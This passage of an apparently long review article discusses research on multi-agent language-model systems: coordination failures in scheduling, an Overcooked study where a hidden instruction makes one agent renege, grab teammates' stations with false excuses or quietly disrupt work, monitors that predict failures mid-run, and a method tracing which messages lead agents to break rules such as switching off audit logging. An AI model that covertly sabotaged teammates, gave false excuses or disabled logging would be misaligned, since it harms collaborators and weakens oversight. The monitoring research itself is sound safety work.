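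At first, each agent kept its conversations separate. While replying to one teaching assistant, the professor's agent couldn't see what the others had told it, so it might have received every fact it needed without ever having access to them all at once. In this setup, scheduling a group meeting with seven assistants succeeded in 20% of runs with GPT-5.4 as the professor's agent and in none with Opus. Some groups kept exchanging messages without settling on a time, and in others, different assistants ended up with different times for the same meeting.

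Opus did worse here because it more often asked everyone when they were free before suggesting a time. This is normally the better strategy, but it only works if the agent can combine the replies. GPT-5.4 more often proposed a time straight away, which succeeded if the time happened to suit everyone.

Individual meetings failed for a different reason. The professor's agent gave out slots in the order students asked, and turned away later students rather than moving an earlier booking. With five students, every student got a meeting in only 60% of runs. The agent could see that a student had no slot but didn't reconsider the schedule.

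The agents were also very bad at ending conversations. One student's agent and one professor's agent, both running GPT-5.4, exchanged 162 messages on average to arrange a single meeting. After booking it, they kept thanking each other and acknowledging each other's confirmations. This is a fairly harmless case of unintended co-stabilisation, in which each polite reply prompts the other agent to send another.

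Chugh and colleagues then tried two changes. First, they gave each agent one shared context for all its conversations. With Opus as the professor's agent and seven assistants, success rose from 0% to 90%, a change far too large to be chance even with ten runs. With GPT-5.4 and five assistants, it rose from 30% to 50%, which could easily be chance. Bookings were still first-come, first-served, and the shared context had side effects. The professor's agent sent updates to students who weren't involved in the meeting, and some students' agents changed existing appointments after mistaking them for the new one.

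The second change was a group channel that delivered all messages to everyone in the same order. Compared with the shared context alone, this cut the number of messages by a factor of at least 20 with GPT-5.4, and of 3 to 10 with Opus. The success rate stayed about the same or improved with GPT-5.4, but tended to fall with Opus, especially in larger groups. The channel did not control when agents wrote their messages, so an agent could be composing a reply to one proposal while another agent was already withdrawing it. Agents talked past each other more often as their number grew.

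The "social harness" of the title is a much bigger proposal, which Chugh and colleagues did not build or test in full. It has five layers: verified identities, ordered communication, filters that check incoming messages, agreed rules about who may speak next and on what, and institutions that investigate misconduct afterwards. Their results support shared context for a coordinating agent and are mixed on ordered messages.

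### Naming the culprit

A group may also know where a problem comes from and still not recover. In the Overcooked experiment by Heo and colleagues, a team of four GPT-5.4 mini players had 180 seconds to chop, cook and serve as many soups as possible, and could chat while they worked. In three quarters of the episodes, a hidden instruction made Player 2 misbehave in about 30% of the relevant actions.

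There were three versions of the misbehaving player. The Reneger agrees to a job in the chat and then does a different one. The Misallocator does its own job but also takes over its teammates' stations, and says it is helping if anyone complains. The Disruptor does what it agreed to and stays in its role, but puts ingredients down on random tables instead of where the next player needs them. Each of the Disruptor's actions looks fairly reasonable, so the problem is visible only in the team's slow progress.

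Under ordinary instructions, the others first remarked on a problem after about 47 actions with the Reneger, 42 with the Misallocator and 77 with the Disruptor. The Disruptor also did the most damage, reducing the average from 7.4 soups to 4.7. Detection took even longer if the Disruptor had a later job in the kitchen. In a small pilot, detection took 138 actions when Player 3 was the Disruptor, apparently because the problems looked like the fault of the players who supplied Player 3.

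The teams eventually named Player 2 in 88% to 97% of episodes, but they were much less likely to name it and describe what was wrong in the same message. The last column below is approximate because it comes from subtracting published averages.

| Misbehaving player | Named | Named and situation described in one message | Soups if described | Soups if only named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reneger | 90% | 61% | 6.4 | 4.8 |
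| Misallocator | 88% | 54% | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| Disruptor | 97% | 31% | 5.0 | 4.6 |

Player 2 couldn't change its behaviour, so the team could recover only by working around it. In nearly half of the corrections aimed at the Reneger, the speaker described the situation and changed its own plans rather than giving Player 2 an order. For example, it might say that the tomatoes were already in the pot and that it would serve. Against the Disruptor, teams mostly repeated themselves, and in 64 of 90 episodes they made the same request at least twice without adding new information. When they did describe the situation, they usually mentioned the missing ingredient but not the table where Player 2 had left it several steps earlier.

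Combining the name with a diagnosis is correlated with a team's recovery, but the correlation is clear only for the Reneger. Causation could also run the other way, since a team that is doing well may have more time and a better view of the kitchen, and therefore write more informative messages.

The high rate of naming is also less impressive than it sounds. When the kitchen stalled, a simple program prompted an agent to speak but didn't tell it why, and the agent had to address a specific teammate by name. With three teammates to choose from, an agent would often pick Player 2 by chance. Heo and colleagues report the recall but not the false-alarm rate, which is how often healthy teams blamed Player 2.

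### The cost of vigilance

If teams fail because agents don't name the responsible player when they diagnose a problem, telling them to do so should help. Heo and colleagues compared the ordinary instructions, which tell agents to point out a bottleneck and ask the relevant player to deal with it, with stricter ones. The stricter instructions tell agents to name the responsible player, state the problem and give a corrective order in one message. The table shows the average number of soups.

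| Team | Ordinary instructions | Stricter instructions |
|---|---|---|
| No misbehaving player | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| With Reneger | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| With Misallocator | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| With Disruptor | 2.7 | 4.8 |

The stricter instructions reduced healthy teams' output by 37.5%. Agents began to treat ordinary delays as some agent's fault and sent unnecessary corrections. Each correction interrupted both the sender and the agent that had to answer. Under the ordinary instructions, many delays resolved on their own.

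On these figures, the stricter instructions help overall only if misbehaviour is very common. In the most favourable case, where every misbehaving player is a Disruptor, they gain 2.1 soups in a team that has one and lose 3.0 in a team that doesn't, so the firm would gain overall only if more than about 59% of its teams had a Disruptor. The gain is also uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper, the same model under ordinary instructions averages 7.4 soups in healthy teams, 6.3 with the Misallocator and 4.7 with the Disruptor. Heo and colleagues don't explain the difference, though the comparison of instructions appears to use only a third as many episodes. Measured against those averages, healthy teams still lose 2.4 soups under the stricter instructions, while the benefit almost disappears.

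The result with the Reneger also fits the theory poorly. Messages containing both a name and a diagnosis were associated with the largest difference in soups with the Reneger, yet telling the agents to write such messages achieved nothing. Heo and colleagues suggest that the teams already wrote them often enough, but the teams did so in only 61% of episodes, which leaves room for improvement. The extra interruptions may have cancelled out a real benefit.

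It is hard to know whether the stricter instructions would do as much harm with other models or tasks, because Heo and colleagues tested them only on GPT-5.4 mini, in one game where every second counts. They repeated the basic experiment with two other sizes of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and a Qwen model, and the Disruptor was always the slowest to detect and the most harmful. A team with a week to prepare a release has time for a few unnecessary questions, but its agents could still hold up sound releases if they treated every delay as a fault.

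### How much weight an objection gets

Adding agents or messages did not reliably help in any of the four settings. The effective remedy depended on why the group was failing. A shared context fixed the failure in the group meetings because the facts had been spread over several conversations. In the debates, the agents already saw everything the others wrote, but many groups still stuck to a wrong answer, since sharing information can't settle which of two conflicting answers is right.

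Objections usually had too little influence in the debates and the consultancy, but in scheduling a single objection could have too much. Chugh and colleagues replaced one teaching assistant's honest agent with one that answered promptly but always had an excuse for why the assistant couldn't attend. The agents then booked the meeting in only 0% to 60% of runs, depending on the model, the group size and how the agents communicated. With GPT-5.4, the professor's agent often booked a time with the others and then cancelled it when the stalling agent complained. With Opus, the professor's agent often booked nothing and waited for the professor to decide.

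Nobody had told the agents how many assistants had to attend or who could postpone the meeting. In the successful runs, the professor's agent booked a time within the week and let the professor decide whether to postpone it. This kept the plan moving while the professor, who had the authority to judge the objection, considered it.

Telling agents to take objections more seriously would therefore help some groups and stall others. A better rule would probably depend on whether anyone can check the objection and how much harm a delay would do. In the invented release, an agent can check in a minute whether the tests covered an older version, but the email to customers can't be undone. The publisher should therefore wait for that check, no matter which agent asks for it or how many others disagree. An agent with a vague worry about quality might instead refer it to a person while the others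 continue with work they can still reverse.

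## Studies that predict failure while a run is under way

Groups of agents often leave their own errors uncorrected, so researchers have begun to train separate monitors. Earlier work looked for the cause only after a run had failed. The Who&When benchmark of 2025 contains failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, with labels for the decisive error and the agent that made it. According to *AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark's creators tried three ways of prompting a language model to find the error: showing it the whole trace at once, going through the trace step by step, and repeatedly halving the trace to narrow down the location.

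Attribution of this kind helps developers fix a system before its next run, but it can't save the run that failed. It is also easier than monitoring, because the model is given a run that is known to contain an error and can read what the error led to. A monitor that works during the run has only the steps so far, which may contain no error, and it has to decide again after every step. If it has an independent 2% chance of raising a false alarm at each step of a sound run, the chance of at least one false alarm in 12 steps is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22%.

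Zhang and colleagues call this task online auditing. After each step, their monitor, AgentForesight-7B, reads the run so far and either lets it continue or raises an alarm that identifies the decisive error and the agent responsible.

### What counts as the decisive error

The formal definition starts from a failed run. Replace step k with a correct one, discard everything after it, and let the agents carry on. The decisive error is at step

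k* = min{k : some correction at step k has some continuation that succeeds}

The word "some" makes this a weak condition. Even a correction that gives the agents one chance in a hundred satisfies it, so the definition can identify a point where a rescue was possible but unlikely.

Zhang and colleagues also describe k* in words, as the earliest step whose error no later continuation can repair. This description can give a different step from the formula. Suppose the publisher in the invented release writes a false "tests passed" on Wednesday, and the tester might still notice before Friday. Under the formula, k* is Wednesday's entry, because correcting it could save the release. Under the verbal description, k* is a later step, perhaps the email to customers, because the agents can still repair Wednesday's error. In one of their maths examples, the researchers follow the verbal description.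 They treat alarms at steps 3 and 4 as premature because the agents could still have recovered, and an alarm at step 6 as correct. A monitor trained on such labels learns to raise the alarm only when the agents can no longer recover.

Both versions fit mutually sustained failure badly because they assume that correcting a single step can save the run. If the publisher renews the false entry whenever the coder reports "ready", correcting it once may change nothing, so such a run may have no decisive error until very late.

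### How the researchers labelled 2,272 traces

Most of the traces come from teams of two agents running GPT-5.4-mini. A coder and a tester wrote short programs, a solver and a verifier worked on maths problems, and a manager and a search agent answered open-ended questions that required files or web research. The corpus has 1,158 sound and 1,114 failed traces.

A run counted as sound only if it reached the right answer with no tool errors and GPT-5.4 judged that every turn stayed on its goal. This keeps bad examples out of the training data, but it also makes the sound runs unusually free of errors. In the debates of Pitre and colleagues, by contrast, nine out of ten successful runs contained at least one error.

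The failed traces came from two sources. For the first, the researchers took a successful run, replaced one turn with a faulty one, and kept the result only if the run then failed. In one coding example, the tester receives a report that all tests passed, then claims to see signs of an off-by-one error and rejects the program. With this method, the researchers know where the error is and that the run succeeds without it. But an injected error may be much easier to spot than a natural one. In the coding example, the tester contradicts the message immediately before its own.

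The second source was runs that had failed on their own. GPT-5.4 read each trace together with the correct answer and proposed candidates for the decisive error in five separate passes. In three further passes, it checked whether each candidate was a real error, whether it caused the failure, and whether it was the earliest error to do so. A candidate qualified only if at least two of these three passes confirmed every point. Zhang and colleagues didn't correct the step and rerun the agents, so the labels are a model's judgment of what would have happened. All eight passes used the same model and could therefore repeat the same mistake, and the researchers report no comparison with human labels.

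They also dropped a failed run if no candidate passed. This probably removed many of the runs in which no single step was to blame, including the mutually sustained failures.

### Training and results

AgentForesight-7B is a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with two rounds of extra training. The first round used pairs of prefixes of a run that differed by one step. The shorter prefix stopped just before the decisive error, so the right verdict was to continue. The longer one included the error, so the right verdict was to raise an alarm. The training made the right verdict more likely than the wrong verdicts the model had produced.

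The second round used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers and shifts towards those that score best. The model earned a full point for letting a sound prefix continue. It earned up to a point for raising an alarm on a prefix that contained the error, depending on how close it came to the labelled step and whether it identified the right agent. It lost a point for a false alarm or a missed error.

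The main measure, Exact-F1, combines the share of failing runs in which the monitor identifies the labelled step with the share of its alarms that identify that step.

| Model | Maths | Coding | Open-ended tasks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentForesight-7B | 77.4 | 78.9 | 48.7 | 66.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50.3 | 49.3 | 41.8 | 46.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.4 | 10.8 | 40.7 | 27.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 10.4 | 38.2 | 14.0 | 21.1 |

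Both rounds of training helped. The first alone raised the overall score to 35.6 and the second alone to 50.4.

The trained monitor leads DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best of the general models, by nearly 30 points in coding but only 7 on open-ended tasks. The researchers had injected the error in all the failed coding runs and 84% of the failed maths runs, but apparently in only about a third of the failed open-ended ones. The monitor may therefore have learned to recognise the researchers' injected errors. The tasks differ in other ways too, so this isn't certain, but 48.7 is probably the better guide to performance on natural errors. The whole comparison also favours the monitor, because it was trained on almost 2,000 examples of how this corpus uses the term "decisive error", while the general models had only a prompt.

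The published percentages make it possible to reconstruct the counts. The test set had 163 failing and 169 sound runs. AgentForesight raised 129 alarms, 125 of them in failing runs, and 97 identified the labelled step. DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised 215 alarms, 142 of them in failing runs, and 88 identified the labelled step. (The paper's appendix defines Exact-F1 without the false alarms in sound runs, but the published scores come out only if they are included.)

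The general model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, detected 87% of the failures, compared with 77% for AgentForesight, which raised no alarm in 38 failing runs. AgentForesight was better at locating errors. It identified the exact step in 59.5% of failing runs (its step accuracy), compared with 54.0% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It also rarely interrupted a sound run, with a false-alarm rate of 2.4% compared with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 43.2%.

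Step accuracy is a stricter measure than detection, and is sometimes unreasonably strict. In one run, the manager had to say whether cypress and ajuga are both genera. It answered "Yes" without looking anything up and repeated the answer in the next turn. The repetition is labeled as the error, but AgentForesight flagged the first answer, so this counts as a miss. AgentForesight was off by one step in 21 of its 28 misplaced alarms.

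In another respect, step accuracy is too lenient, because it compares the step that the monitor identifies with the label but ignores when the alarm came. In one false alarm, AgentForesight flagged step 10 because of a test result that appears in the trace only at step 11. An alarm in a failing run could likewise identify the right step long after the other agents had built on it.

### False alarms when failures are rare

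About half of the runs in the test set fail, far more than most organisations would tolerate. The next table applies the same rates to 1,000 runs, of which 50 fail.

| Outcome | AgentForesight-7B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Failing runs with an alarm | 38 | 44 |
| Failing runs with an alarm at the right step | 30 | 27 |
| Sound runs with an alarm | 23 | 410 |
| Precision | 63% | 10% |

The two monitors place about the same number of alarms correctly, but someone using the general model would have to check more than 450 alarms to find the 27 that are correctly placed, compared with about 60 alarms for AgentForesight. If only 5 runs in 1,000 failed, even AgentForesight's alarms would be right only about one time in seven.

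The estimate of 23 false alarms is uncertain because it rests on four cases in 169 runs. Given sampling error alone, the true number could be from about 6 to 57. The sound runs were also selected to be clean, which may make the rate look too low. Three of the four false alarms occurred in maths runs where the verifier got a wrong result and then corrected itself. Ordinary successful runs contain many such recoveries, so the monitor would probably raise more false alarms in practice.

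DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 43% isn't a fixed property of general models either, because an organisation could require two alarms in a row before it stops a run. This would reduce false alarms but add some delay. But the small monitor is also faster and cheaper. It took about one second per step on a single H200 graphics processor, whereas DeepSeek-V4-Pro took 26 seconds and cost about $3 per 1,000 steps.

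Zhang and colleagues advise against letting the monitor stop runs automatically. They recommend graded responses, with a person involved when safety is at stake.

### Predicting the outcome instead of the error

Labelling decisive errors takes a lot of work and the labels are uncertain, but the final outcome of a run is often easy to check. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) therefore trained monitors on outcomes, using more than 62,000 traces from four benchmarks in which agents browse websites, serve customers or work at a computer's command line. The paper doesn't describe these as multi-agent tasks, so the results show what a monitor can learn from traces in general rather than from conflicts between agents.

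PrefixGuard turns each step into a record of the action, the tool and the result, and sorts the records into 16 or 32 types of event that it learns during training. A small neural network reads the sequence of events and updates a risk score after every step. The score estimates the chance that the run will end in failure within a horizon the user chooses, which can be a set number of steps, such as three, or the whole rest of the run. The researchers set the alarm threshold so that about 10% of successful runs would trigger a false alarm.

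| Benchmark | Horizon | Failing runs with an alarm | Sound runs with an alarm | Average share of the run left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 3 steps | 51% | 7% | 4% |
| WebArena | Any | 66% | 9% | 40% |
| τ²-Bench | 3 steps | 99.7% | 12% | 17% |
| τ²-Bench | Any | 88% | 11% | 55% |
| SkillsBench | 3 steps | 74% | 9% | 6% |
| SkillsBench | Any | 70% | 10% | 56% |
| TerminalBench | 3 steps | 96% | 10% | 22% |
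| TerminalBench | Any | 88% | 11% | 62% |

The last column is an average over all failing runs, counting those that got no alarm as zero. A longer horizon gave much earlier warnings but missed more failures on three of the four benchmarks. The choice of horizon depends on what the user wants to do with a warning. Three steps of warning may be enough to block an irreversible action but not to redo the work.

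The monitor may be able to warn more than half a run ahead because every task in the test set also occurs in the training set. TerminalBench has 34,397 runs of 89 tasks, or nearly 400 runs per task, so a monitor could learn to recognize a task from a few characteristic words and predict failure because agents usually fail at it. It would then be predicting from the task's difficulty rather than detecting an error in the run. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured performance on unseen tasks or agents.

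Outcomes can also be misleading labels. Huang and colleagues checked 265 retail runs that τ²-Bench counted as successful and found that 21 had broken at least one tool-use rule. A monitor trained on outcomes learns to treat such runs as sound.

Much of the AgentForesight team later switched to predicting outcomes too. In *Dream2Discern*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained language models with four or eight billion parameters to estimate from each prefix whether the run would eventually fail. At each training step, the program first looks for a small change to the model's weights that makes its current predictions worse, then trains the model to predict correctly despite that change. This produces difficult practice cases without new traces. The finished monitor runs without the change.

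On the AgentForesight corpus, Dream2Discern classified 91% of the test runs correctly. But to catch 95% of the failing runs, it would also have to flag 32% to 39% of the successful ones, depending on model size. A version without the weight changes reached 90% to 91% accuracy, so most of Dream2Discern's accuracy seems to come from ordinary training on outcomes.

Alarms came much earlier in a run on some benchmarks than on others. On the AgentForesight corpus, the published scores imply that an average of 47% to 64% of a failing run remained when the larger model raised its alarm, again counting missed failures as zero. On StepShield, a collection of traces in which an agent either follows or violates a policy, the corresponding range for the smaller model was 15% to 35%.

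### New systems

Of the three monitors, only AgentForesight was tested on systems it hadn't seen in training. On Who&When, its step accuracy was 57.7%, compared with 38.1% for GPT-4.1, the best of the general models. Zhang and colleagues conclude that AgentForesight generalises beyond its own corpus.

The scores are less convincing than they look. They correspond to fractions with different denominators, such as 15 out of 26 for AgentForesight and 16 out of 43 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, apparently because the researchers scored each model only on the runs in which it raised an alarm. If both models saw the same runs, they found the right step about equally often, and AgentForesight scored higher because it raised alarms in fewer runs. Who&When also contains only failed runs, so this test can't show how often AgentForesight would interrupt sound runs in an unfamiliar system.

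In a second test, reported in *Dream2Discern*, Zhang and colleagues ran AgentForesight on StepShield without retraining it and set its alarm threshold separately. AgentForesight classified 79% of the runs correctly, where guessing would give 50%. But to catch 95% of the violations, it would have flagged 78% of the sound runs. Zhang and colleagues had to shorten the inputs, so AgentForesight might have done better with the full inputs.

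Dream2Discern reached 88% to 90% on StepShield incident types that it hadn't seen in training. It had trained on other incidents from the same benchmark, so this isn't a test on a new system. Zhang and colleagues also report that 26 of the 332 test runs in the AgentForesight corpus share a source task with training runs, which may slightly inflate both monitors' results.

The performance of general models depends strongly on the kind of failure. Claude Sonnet 4.6, without special training, classified 87% of the StepShield runs correctly but only 64% of those in the AgentForesight corpus. A policy violation can be visible in the text of the trace, whereas a wrong answer may look fine to anyone who hasn't solved the problem. GPT-5.4 did no better than chance at ranking the AgentForesight runs by risk, although it had labelled the natural failures in that corpus when given the whole trace and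 the correct answer. A model that can attribute failures after a run may therefore still be poor at predicting them during one.

A firm that wants a monitor for its own release agents should test it on their past runs, including plenty that ended well.

### Warnings from the pattern of answers

A monitor may be able to predict failure without interpreting what the agents write. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre and colleagues tried to predict errors in debates using only which agent gave which answer and how confidently. They used 152 pairs of debates. Both debates in a pair addressed the same question, but one ended with the right answer and the other with a wrong one. A language model that wasn't given the outcome marked the round in which an error began.

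After each round, the early-warning model predicts whether a certain error will begin in the next one. It uses 40 measurements, such as the size of the majority, how many agents have just changed their answer, and whether any agent has gone back to an earlier answer. It then takes a vote among 300 decision trees, each with slightly different rules learned from the training debates. The researchers tested it on one pair at a time after training it on the other 151.

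They covered three errors: premature consensus, failure to resolve a disagreement, and failure to recover after an agent answers "unknown". Their baselines were a rule that warns whenever the agents disagree, and GPT-4.1-mini, a language model that read the whole debate so far. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Error and method | Recall | Precision | False-alarm rate |
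|---|---|---|---|
| Premature consensus: early-warning model | 69% | 60% | 36% |
| Premature consensus: warn if agents disagree | 97% | 45% | 93% |
| Premature consensus: GPT-4.1-mini | 46% | 46% | 43% |
| Unresolved disagreement: early-warning model | 70% | 52% | 53% |
| Unresolved disagreement: warn if agents disagree | 96% | 46% | 92% |
| Unresolved disagreement: GPT-4.1-mini | 33% | 46% | 32% |
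| No recovery after "unknown": early-warning model | 74% | 88% | 4% |
| No recovery after "unknown": warn if agents disagree | 98% | 32% | 93% |
| No recovery after "unknown": GPT-4.1-mini | 63% | 72% | 11% |

The simple rule caught nearly every error because it warned in nearly every debate. GPT-4.1-mini was close to chance on the first two errors, since it warned about as often in debates without the error as in those with it. The early-warning model did better than either, but its warnings of an unresolved disagreement were barely useful, since it was right in 58% of debates and never warning would have been right in 55%.

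It did well only on the third error, which is the easiest to predict because an agent has to answer "unknown" first. A rule that warns whenever an agent answers "unknown" had a recall of 92% and a precision of 74%, about as good overall as the trained model.

In their introduction, Pitre and colleagues claim "very high recall" for warnings of persistent wrong framing, premature consensus and oscillating consensus. But they report early-warning results only for premature consensus, where the model missed almost a third of the cases. The only methods with very high recall were simple ones that warned almost every time.

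More seriously, all three errors were about as common in debates that ended with the right answer as in those that ended with a wrong one. Even a perfect forecast of premature consensus would therefore do little to predict whether a debate will fail. This also casts doubt on the main comparison by Pitre and colleagues, who found premature consensus far more often in failed debates. That gap apparently vanished when the questions were the same and the annotator did not know the outcome, so harder questions and different labelling may explain much of it.

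The labels are also noisy, which limits how reliably any monitor can predict them. When the researchers had the same annotator label premature consensus twice, the two runs agreed on 81% of debates, with a kappa of 0.62.

### From prediction to prevention

A correct prediction doesn't show that anyone could have prevented the failure. The prediction may be right because the task is beyond the agents' abilities, in which case an early warning saves computing time but the task still fails. It may also be right because the action that causes the failure has already happened, such as the publisher sending the email.

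The possible responses to a warning also depend on what the monitor predicts. A risk score gives a reason to pause the run or call a person, but it doesn't show what to fix. An alarm that identifies a step lets the agents go back to just before it, but if the step is the wrong one, they may redo good work and keep the error.

Zhang and colleagues ran a small related experiment while preparing Dream2Discern. They had GPT-5.4-mini replace one action in maths and coding runs, without being given the run's outcome, and then let the agents continue. This produced 326 continuations with a verified result. Of those from failed runs, 85.7% succeeded.

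Nearly all failed maths and coding runs in this corpus contain an injected error, which disappears if the agents resume from a point before it, whatever the edit was. The researchers didn't resume any runs without an edit for comparison, so the result doesn't establish that most of the failures were avoidable. They also didn't use an alarm to choose which action to edit. The experiment was meant to show that editing a trace can invalidate its label, and it does show that.

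To find out whether warnings help, researchers would have to act on a random half of a monitor's alarms, ignore the other half, and compare the outcomes. They would have to include false alarms, because intervening can cause a run to fail that would otherwise have succeeded. None of these four studies did this, and Huang and colleagues call for controlled intervention studies as a next step.

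## Experiments that intervene after a warning

Acting on an accurate warning doesn't always help. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks with and without a monitor that could interrupt the agent. The monitor was very good at distinguishing failures from successes in recorded runs. But in live runs on two of the three sets of tasks, its interventions never raised the agent's success rate and sometimes cut it by more than half.

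### The break-even point

Suppose an agent fails a share p of its tasks when left alone. An intervention rescues some of these failures, at the recovery rate r, and spoils some of the successes, at the disruption rate d. Out of all tasks, it rescues p·r and spoils (1 − p)·d, so the success rate changes by

Δ = p·r − (1 − p)·d

The intervention helps if p·r is greater than (1 − p)·d. Collecting the terms that contain p gives p(r + d) > d, and therefore

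p > d/(r + d)

If an intervention rescues runs that would have failed at the same rate as it spoils runs that would have succeeded, it helps only when the agent fails more than half of its tasks. If the rescue rate is three times the spoil rate, it helps when the agent fails more than 25% of its tasks.

Vasudev and colleagues suggest measuring these rates in a small pilot before switching a monitor on. They tried this with Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on 50 tasks from ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent does chores. The agent failed 89% of the tasks on its own. The intervention rescued 12% of the failures and spoiled 56% of the successes, so the break-even point was 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56), or 82%. The failure rate was above it, and the expected gain was

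0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 = 0.107 − 0.062 = 0.045

or 4.5 percentage points. If an agent with the same two rates failed only 40% of its tasks, the result would be 0.4 × 0.12 − 0.6 × 0.56 = −0.288, a loss of about 29 points.

The formula is an accounting identity, so it always fits the runs that supplied its numbers. It can predict results on other tasks only if the pilot's rates hold there. On the full set of 202 ALFWorld tasks, the agent failed 94% of the time without the monitor, and the pilot's rates would imply a gain of about 8 points. The actual gains were between 1.1 and 2.8 points, so the pilot's rates correctly predicted an improvement but overstated its size. The pilot's disruption rate rested on very few cases. Its percentages are consistent with 150 runs, of which only 16 succeeded without the monitor, and the intervention caused 9 of those 16 to fail.

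A firm whose agents rarely fail will see too few failures in a small pilot to estimate a recovery rate. If two releases in 100 go wrong, a pilot of 50 will contain about one failure.

### Accurate alarms and worse results

The monitor was a very small language model trained on 7,636 steps from tasks in HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from several texts, and GAIA, which tests general assistants on tasks such as web research. Its AUROC was 0.94, which means that a random step from a failing run gets a higher risk score than a random step from a successful run 94% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The test used only 21 tasks, none of which appeared in the training data.

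When the estimated risk exceeded 60%, the program intervened in one of two ways. Rollback undid the agent's last action and let it try again. Append let the action stand and added a warning that the action might lead to failure. The researchers tested four variants, using each method with the raw risk scores and with scores they had recalibrated to be less overconfident.

| Tasks | Agent's model | Success without monitor | Change, best variant | Change, worst variant |
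|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen3-8B | 57.0% | −2.3 | −7.3 |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 0.0 | −3.6 |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | −25.5 | −29.3 |
| GAIA | Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | −4.4 | −10.0 |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | −3.3 | −11.1 |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | −30.0 | −34.5 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3-8B | 5.8% | +2.8 | +1.1 |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | +1.1 | −1.3 |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | +0.5 | −0.8 |

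Even the best variant lowered MiniMax's GAIA score by 30 points, while the largest gain anywhere was 2.8 points. Vasudev and colleagues treat that gain as evidence only of the effect's direction. The GAIA figures for the other two models are also uncertain because the test used only 30 tasks.

The harm came from interrupting agents that already had the right answer. In every case the researchers counted as a disruption, the agent would have succeeded within its first two steps. When asked what year a certain radio variety show began, one agent correctly answered 1974, but after three interventions and a long search it settled on 2004. With MiniMax, the share of HotPotQA runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%, because the agent used up its steps on retries. A more detailed warning, which the agent's own model wrote for the situation, helped Qwen a little but reduced MiniMax's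 success rate from 36.7% to 24.7%.

Vasudev and colleagues therefore advise against intervening in the first two steps. This advice suits questions that an agent can answer immediately, but not every task. On ALFWorld, a rule that allowed only late interventions removed the whole gain.

They also conclude that the agent's response to being corrected matters more than the monitor's accuracy. Their main evidence is a calculation for a perfect monitor, which would interrupt only the runs that would fail without intervention. With rollback on HotPotQA, it would have raised success by 4.0 to 7.7 points, which limits how much better prediction could help in that setting.

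The same calculation shows, though, that accuracy matters a great deal for avoiding harm. MiniMax answered 64% of the questions without a monitor, about 38% with the real one, and would have answered 68% with a perfect one. A perfect monitor can't spoil a sound run because it never interrupts one, but the real monitor evidently interrupted many. In one batch of 100 HotPotQA tasks, it stepped in at least three times on 78, although Qwen failed only 42 when left alone. Interrupting equally often at random moments led to almost the same success rate (49% compared with 51%).

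The AUROC of 0.94 comes from recorded runs in which nobody intervened. Once the monitor intervened, the agent often abandoned its answer and started searching, which triggered further alarms. Testing a monitor only on such runs would miss this effect.

Running the task twice may be better than correcting it halfway. If someone could always pick the better of two complete runs, success on HotPotQA would rise by 6.7 to 11.0 points, more than with perfectly timed rollbacks. This also means that agents often fail and succeed on the same task by chance, so the intervention probably didn't cause some of the apparent recoveries and disruptions. The published counts of both are also hard to reconcile with the success rates, which are the safer evidence. Vasudev and colleagues list 66 recoveries and 31 disruptions for Qwen on HotPotQA and GAIA together, which would be a net gain, yet every variant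 lowered the success rate on both benchmarks.

All of these tests used single agents and crude interventions that didn't identify a specific error. The formula also applies to groups because it only counts outcomes, but the rates may be very different. Interrupting one agent can delay the others, and in the Overcooked experiment, stricter vigilance alone cut the output of healthy teams by more than a third. Recovery may also be harder. If a monitor undoes the publisher's last entry in the status file, the tester may already have read it and will act on it anyway. On the other hand, agents in a group influence each other through messages, which a program can remove.

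### Deleting every copy of a claim

Chidichimo (2026), in *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems*, deleted messages from an agent's view and asked it to decide again, to find out which messages lead it to break a rule. The method, Collective Dependence Analysis, first measures support, h(S), which is how strongly the agent prefers the prohibited action to an alternative when it sees only the set of messages S. h is in bits, and each additional bit doubles the odds of the prohibited action. The method limits h to values between 0 and 4.

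If M is the full set of messages, each message i has two scores:

necessity: δᵢ = h(M) − h(M without i)

sufficiency: sᵢ = h(only i) − h(no messages)

Suppose the publisher must not upload an untested version, but the coder and the tester have both written that the tests cover the new version. Let h be 0 if the publisher sees neither message, 3 if it sees one, and 4 if it sees both. Each message then has a sufficiency of 3 but a necessity of only 1. With both messages, the odds of an upload are 16 to 1 (a 94% probability). Deleting one message lowers the odds only to 8 to 1 (89%), so anyone who deletes one message at a time will conclude that neither matters much, even though deleting both brings the odds down to even or lower.

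Redundant messages like these are hard to deal with because either can have the same effect without the other. Messages can also have an effect only in combination. If an agent reads in one message that the audit logs go to a server called Kestrel and in another that Kestrel needs maintenance, it may switch off the logging only because it has read both, so deleting either message is enough to prevent this. The program therefore scores each message individually, shortlists up to eight, tests every combination of them, and selects the smallest deletion that removes most of the support.

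Chidichimo then let the agents decide again, many times per case. The table shows how often they repeated the unwanted decision.

| Cases | Nothing deleted | Most necessary message deleted | Same number deleted at random | The method's selection deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with planted messages | 93% | 45% | 88% | 6% |
| Conversations the agents wrote themselves | 98% | 64% | 92% | 9% |
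| False belief about a colleague's travel | 58% | 50% | 41% | 2% |
| Votes against an innocent player | 89% | 60% | 75% | 39% |

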